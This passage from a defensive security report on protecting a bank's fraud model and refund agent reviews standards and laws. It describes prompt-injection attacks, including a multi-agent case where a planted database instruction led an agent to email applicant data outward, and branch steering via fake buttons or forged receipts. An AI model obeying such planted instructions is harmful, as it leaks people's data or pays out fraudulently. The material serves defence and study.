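That means 50 attacks in 1,000 get through instead of one. A fourth control that missed the same attacks would still let about 50 through. A limit on the refund tool doesn't depend on the attack's wording. If the bank added that instead and it stopped 90% of those 50, five would succeed.

The red team can estimate how much the controls' failures overlap by running each test attack through all three controls with blocking switched off and recording which controls miss it. With blocking on, the team couldn't see whether later controls would have caught an attack that an earlier one stopped. If the team tries 200 attacks and each control misses 20, all three would miss the same attack 0.2 times on average if their failures were independent. If all three miss ten of the attacks, their failures are not independent, and they tend to miss the same attacks.

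Even the 5% describes the testers' mix of attacks, and a thief will keep resending whatever works.

### Who should run it?

The existing SOC is the obvious place to run the programme if the organisation has only a few AI systems, because it already has a queue, a rota and the authority to respond to incidents. Its weakness is a lack of AI expertise. A tier 1 analyst may not be able to tell whether a fraud model has been poisoned or customers' habits have changed. Analysts also have to divide their attention between the new alerts and thousands of ordinary ones.

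A company with dozens of models may do better with a separate AI security team. Its specialists can try an attack that worked on one agent against all the others, and set the same release gates for everyone. But a small specialist team can't cover nights. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people working 40 hours each, even before holidays. A separate team also adds another handover during an incident, and other engineers may start to see the security of their models as somebody else's job.

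Security engineers who work inside the machine learning teams can make changes fastest, because they know the code and can edit it. *SecMLOps* describes an engineer of this kind who looks after operational security, responds to incidents and carries out security tests. That is a lot for one person, who also ends up testing their own work. An engineer who reports to the manager launching the agent may also find it hard to delay the launch. If each team has its own engineer, security standards may come to differ between teams.

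Organisations can mix these arrangements. Kalin and colleagues recommend training people in one another's jobs and letting them belong to more than one team. The bank could make the SOC responsible for the queue, the alerts and the playbooks, place one security engineer with the data scientists to run the release gates, and hire testers who report to neither the SOC nor the data scientists. Neither Kalin and colleagues nor *SecMLOps* compared ways of organising the work, so this suggestion is a judgement about a bank with two systems and eight analysts.

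### Microsoft's benchmark as a ready-made set of controls

An organisation that doesn't want to write its own list of controls can start with a published one. Cheng (2025), in *Announcing Microsoft cloud security benchmark v2 (public preview)*, introduced a version of Microsoft's general security benchmark that covers AI for the first time. It has seven AI controls:

| Control | What it requires | At the bank |
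|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | Use only approved models | The model registry and release gates |
| AI-2 | Filter inputs, processing and outputs | The guardrail |
| AI-3 | Give the model safety instructions | The agent's instructions |
| AI-4 | Give the agent's functions as few permissions as possible | A refund tool that pays only the account or card that paid |
| AI-5 | Have people approve critical actions | Staff who handle refunds to new accounts |
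| AI-6 | Monitor and detect attacks | The refund rule |
| AI-7 | Keep red-teaming | The retest with changed attacks |

The last two controls contain the feedback loop. Under AI-6, Microsoft advises organisations to simulate attacks and update their detection rules based on the results. Under AI-7, it recommends monthly or quarterly exercises, central records of attack success rates and follow-up tests of every fix.

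The benchmark is less helpful for deciding what to do first. Microsoft rates all of AI-1 to AI-6 as "must have", although they don't offer equal protection. AI-3 includes telling the model to ignore user input that contradicts its instructions, but adapted attacks have beaten defences based on wording more than 95% of the time. AI-4 is much stronger. It requires the organisation to list each function's permitted actions, block everything else by default and issue short-lived access tokens.

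The seven controls also leave some work to other parts of the programme. Microsoft puts the classification and encryption of data in a separate part of the benchmark, and none of the AI controls is a playbook for restoring a compromised model. The examples use Microsoft's own products, but the bank could apply most of the controls with other tools.

### Is it better to limit an agent than to watch it?

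Some researchers think detection gets too much attention. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Filters make an attack harder but can't guarantee that it will fail, so the researchers recommend limiting what agents can do.

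CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known example. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. One language model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A second model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of policies before every tool call.

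To issue a refund, the program might extract the purchase number from an email, search the bank's records for the card used, and refund that card. An instruction hidden in the email could change the purchase number but could not add a payment to another account. A policy could then check that the purchase belonged to the customer.

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but the bank's agent takes requests from strangers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar case, a shop's customer service chatbot, and suggest letting the model choose only from a fixed list of safe requests. The bank's list could include "refund this purchase to the card used to pay for it" and leave out refunds to any other account. Customers with unusual problems would have to wait for a person.

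The evidence for CaMeL is encouraging but has limits. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Injections succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Two older models accounted for nearly all of the successful injections without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 injected tasks without it, but the attacks were a fixed set, and a determined attacker might do better.

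CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it cut the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL as performing tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. The two accounts are based on different tests, and the newer one involves several agents working together. If the loss in success rate keeps shrinking as models improve, it will become a weaker objection to using CaMeL.

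The guarantee can also fail when one protected agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents working together to send a summary of job applicants to a co-worker on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the instruction as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which took the whole request as its user's instructions and sent the email. The researchers stopped such attacks by making agents pass data separately from instructions, much as the bank's untrusted mark has to stay with a note when the agent copies it.

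An attacker may also succeed without adding a step to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. In its examples, a fake button on a web page leads an agent to take a dangerous step that its plan already allowed. If the bank's plan were to pay when a receipt shows faulty goods and ask staff otherwise, a forged receipt could steer the agent towards paying. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists further open problems, including how to check the meaning of free text inside an otherwise valid request.

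People who argue for detection point to gaps like these. Microsoft (2025) says it combines prevention, detection and limits on the damage to defend against indirect prompt injection. It uses methods that usually work, such as classifiers, alongside fixed rules that block known ways of stealing data. Detection also covers design mistakes. If an engineer accidentally removed the limit on the refund tool, a rule that compared each payment with the purchase record could catch the first wrong refund.

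The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives some support to the argument for design, but doesn't claim that design can eliminate the risk of prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares a language model to a deputy whom an outsider can trick into misusing special powers. Programmers can fix this weakness in ordinary software, but the article calls language models "inherently confusable". It advises organisations to reduce the risk and the possible damage, and to reconsider using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

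The case for putting design first is strongest where the bank can state exactly what the agent may do. The bank knows where a refund should go, so the refund tool should enforce that before the SOC spends time on rules about suspicious wording. But the bank can't list every misleading sentence the agent might write to a customer, and it can't limit the fraud model in the same way, because that model's purpose is to approve and hold payments. The bank still depends on testing and detection for those risks.

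## What do standards and laws require, and what do organisations have in place?

The bank can choose its controls based on what it might lose, but auditors, customers and regulators will compare those choices with published standards and laws. The most detailed standards are voluntary, and the main security duties in the best-known AI law do not apply to either of the bank's two systems.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

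Many security teams already organise their work around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of results that an organisation should achieve. The framework groups these results under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to AI. NIST published the preliminary draft, IR 8596, on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January.

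The draft has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, such as the bank's fraud model. "Defend" covers using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. The bank's triage agent falls under both "Defend" and "Secure", because it sorts alerts and is also an AI system that the bank has to secure against hostile text in the logs.

Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a legal commentary, explains that the draft keeps the framework's existing entries and adds AI considerations and a proposed priority to each. Mondaq's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* says Priority 1 marks the activities that matter most where AI and security meet. Under one existing entry, for example, organisations should produce log records and make them available for monitoring. The bank already does this for its servers, so the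 draft gives it a reason to check whether the refund tool does the same.

Participants at a workshop in January discussed what the next draft of the Cyber AI Profile needed. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists themes including consistent terms for AI, more specific advice based on risk, and worked use cases. Participants also raised the profile's stability over time, which matters to a small SOC that would have to redo its mapping after every revision.

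Nobody has to follow the profile merely because NIST published it. Mondaq expects that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use it as a benchmark for reasonable security, but this is a prediction by lawyers about a draft. The bank should therefore use the profile to find gaps and wait for a later version before promising anyone that it complies.

### The control overlays

The profile describes results but not how to achieve them. NIST's control overlays are meant to be more specific, and draw on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies have to use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with enhancements and guidance, produced by tailoring a standard baseline.

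The catalogue's control on least privilege limits each user or program to the access it needs. For an ordinary payment program, the bank might list the databases the program can open. For the support agent, the bank would also need to list the tools the agent can call, the largest refund it can pay and the accounts it can pay into. An overlay could set out these additional items, so that each organisation doesn't have to work them out alone.

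NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. The fraud model would come under predictive AI and the support agent under single agents. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an outline of IR 8605, which explains the method, and IR 8605A, which covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI.

### Late drafts and a new name

In May, Victoria Pillitteri of NIST said she expected the next version of the profile and a draft overlay for predictive AI in the summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The overlay for agents was to follow in late summer or early autumn, and NIST planned to finish the guidance by 2027. She wanted to release the drafts one after another so that comments on each could improve the next.

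This timetable appears to have slipped. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave the project's status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no draft newer than December 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page, updated on 20 October, listed the January outline of the overlays but no full draft. An organisation that planned to build its agent controls on the finished overlay would do better to start without it.

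Both projects now use "SI" instead of "AI" because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to change earlier documents. NIST renamed the overlays project from COSAiS to COSIS in October but did not change the older files.

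MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that the order defines SI as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so only the name has changed. The new term therefore includes the bank's fraud model, although most researchers reserve "super intelligence" for machines far more capable than people. The abbreviation may also confuse security teams, because SP 800-53 already uses "SI" for its system and information integrity controls. It may help to search for NIST's guidance under both the old and new names.

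NIST did publish related work in November. NIST (2026) released a draft attack taxonomy, SP 2400-102, which focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. A week earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants. The findings include an update to SP 800-61, the incident response guide, as future work. The taxonomy could help the bank name attacks on its agent consistently, but it cannot replace a list of controls.

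### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes security a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for certain decisions about employment, education and credit, and some AI components of regulated products. The main duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

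A high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and must resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
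- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't name prompt injection, but it covers inputs designed to make a model err, and an email written to mislead an agent is hard to distinguish from those. It also requires providers to detect data poisoning and respond to it, so trying to prevent it isn't enough. Other articles require data governance, automatic logs, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents.

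The Act leaves "appropriate" largely undefined. It sets no threshold for attack success rates and does not specify how many poisoned examples a provider's checks should catch. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, and the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties partly because those standards were late.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

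Even if the bank operates in the EU, Article 15 would probably not apply to its fraud model, which decides whether to hold customers' payments, or to its support agent. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness but expressly excepts those used to detect financial fraud. Refunds are not on the list either. Article 15 would apply if the bank built a model to decide who gets a loan, although an intruder who poisoned the fraud model might cost the bank more.

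### The duties of the agent's supplier

The company that supplies the agent's language model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. All such providers must inform businesses that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations, with some exceptions for open-source models. The security duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can designate other models.

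The provider of such a model must test it adversarially and document the tests, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

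The bank can ask its supplier about these duties, but they do not cover the bank's own design. Even if the supplier protected its weights perfectly and tested its model at length, the bank could still give the agent a refund tool that can pay any account, which the supplier's red team has probably never seen.

### ETSI EN 304 223

EN 304 223, a standard from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, sets baseline security requirements for the whole life of an AI system. Its 13 principles range from secure design to the disposal of data and models. The standard is based on a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025, so it is a natural starting point for a British bank.

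The standard covers most of what this bank has set up. It requires organisations to track and protect their data, models and prompts, secure their supply chain, test systems before release, log what systems and users do, and keep a plan for incidents and recovery. It divides this work among developers, system operators and data custodians. The bank develops and operates its fraud model but only operates the language model it rents, so it would need its supplier's help with some requirements.

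EN 304 223 is a European Standard (EN), so national standards bodies have to adopt it as a national standard. Companies don't have to follow it, though a customer could make it binding by writing it into a contract. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duties if the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write those standards. Compliance with EN 304 223 is therefore useful evidence of careful work, but a provider can't rely on it as proof that it meets Article 15.

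### Rules for banks

Financial regulators can impose duties where the AI Act does not. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 and covers banks' computer systems, including those that run models. A bank has to send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Institutions that regulators select must also undergo realistic attack exercises at least every three years. If an attacker stopped the fraud model from working, the bank could have to report it even though the model is not high-risk under the AI Act.

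The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The framework's sixteen components include data governance, cybersecurity, performance monitoring and testing. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because the technology mostly changes risks that banks already manage.

The framework ranks systems by what could go wrong, how much they can do on their own and how closely people supervise them. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore need stricter controls than a complex model that only drafts internal text. By this reasoning, the bank's refund agent needs more attention than an assistant that summarises meetings, even if both use the same language model. The OCC applies its older principles for managing model risk to models that are neither generative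 nor agents, which would include the fraud model.

The framework is guidance for examiners and calls its controls "illustrative", so a bank does not break a law by choosing others. A bank would still be unwise to ignore questions that an examiner is likely to ask. In October 2024, New York's financial regulator similarly recommended ways to reduce AI risks under its existing cybersecurity rules.

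The table compares the main documents. The NSA's data guidance covers data security in the most depth, and Microsoft's benchmark is a more practical list for engineers, but both are voluntary.

| Document | Legal force | Data security | MLSecOps | Monitoring | Red teaming | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft profile | Voluntary | Yes | Partly, through secure development | Yes | Security tests and exercises | Yes |
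| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Partly, through risk and quality management | Yes | Testing, but not red teaming by name | Response to attacks, reports of serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding now | Protection of the model | No detailed list | Tracking of serious incidents | Yes | Reports of serious incidents |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security testing | Yes |
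| OCC's framework | Guidance for examiners | Yes | Partly, through model risk management | Yes | Testing | Yes, under resilience |

None of the requirements in the table sets a maximum acceptable attack success rate. Two banks could both meet the requirement to test, one by running 20 old prompts and the other by running adaptive attacks for a month.

### What organisations report

Many of the figures people quote about AI breaches come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. IBM, which sells security and AI governance products, paid for the research, and the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether one had occurred. Among those with an AI breach, 97% said they lacked proper access controls for AI.

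The same report found that 63% of the organisations had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Of those with a policy, only 34% regularly checked for AI tools that employees used without permission, which suggests that many policies are poorly enforced.

IBM's figure of 13% for AI breaches applies only to organisations that had a breach of some kind, because its sample contains no others. If a fifth of all organisations had a data breach in a year, and the sample represented them well, 2.6% of all organisations would have had an AI breach. The true figure could be higher, since an organisation that doesn't log its models may never learn that someone attacked them.

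A more recent survey is more encouraging. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, which surveyed about 800 business and security leaders, 64% said their organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. The Forum produced the report with Accenture, which sells security services. The two years' samples differ, so some of the rise may reflect who answered. A process can also be anything from a full technical test to a form the supplier fills in.

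The SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 444 respondents is closer to the work of a SOC, but its AI figures mostly cover tools that analysts use. Security vendors commonly sponsor SANS surveys and have an interest in questions about the products they sell.

*When the Playbook Breaks* found that AI inventories are more common than incident plans. Organisations may write inventories first because listing systems takes less work than rehearsing a rollback. But an inventory may omit some systems, such as a chatbot that one department bought recently, and the person answering the survey would have no way of knowing.

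Good figures on monitoring and red teaming are scarcer. "Red teaming" has no agreed meaning, so one firm might report doing it after an afternoon of trying offensive prompts, and another only after six months of attacks on the whole system. A better survey would record when testers last attacked a named system, whether any attack succeeded and whether anyone retested the fix.

### Why the 97% does not show that controls work

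Access controls probably prevent some AI breaches, but IBM's finding that 97% of organisations with AI breaches lacked them can't show this without a comparison with organisations that had no breach. If nearly every organisation lacks these controls, nearly every breached organisation will lack them too, whether or not the controls prevent breaches.

Let *B* mean that an organisation running AI has an AI breach, *N* that it lacks the controls and *C* that it has them. The risk without controls, divided by the risk with them, is

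P(*B* | *N*) / P(*B* | *C*) = [ P(*N* | *B*) / P(*C* | *B*) ] × [ P(*C*) / P(*N*) ]

IBM's figure supplies the first bracket, 0.97/0.03, or about 32. The second depends on how common the controls are among all organisations that run AI:

| Share of all organisations lacking the controls | Breach risk without them, compared with the risk with them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32 times as high |
| 90% | 3.6 times as high |
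| 97% | The same |
| 99% | One-third as high |

The same 97% is therefore compatible with controls that seem to work extremely well, do nothing or even do harm. The first bracket is itself uncertain, because 13% of 600 is 78 organisations and only about two of them had the controls. If one more had reported having them, the ratio would have dropped from 38 to 25.

Even a proper comparison could mislead, because organisations with access controls for AI may also have more security staff, better backups and fewer old servers, any of which could explain a lower breach rate. The answers also depend on hindsight. A security manager whose model has been stolen is likely to say that its access controls were not "proper", while a manager with identical controls and no known theft may call them adequate.

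Controls that detect attacks can look harmful in a survey, because organisations can only report the breaches they notice. Suppose 1,000 organisations monitor their AI models and 1,000 don't, and attackers breach the AI systems of 100 organisations in each group. If the organisations that monitor notice 80 of their breaches and the others notice 20, a survey would find four times as many reported breaches among those that monitor.

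Researchers could get stronger evidence by recording each organisation's controls and then running the same outside checks for breaches at all of them over the next few years. A large company could go further by running an experiment on its own systems. If it had 200 agents and could add a new limit to only half of them this quarter, it could choose that half at random, have testers send the same adaptive attacks to all 200, and compare how many harmful actions succeed in each group.
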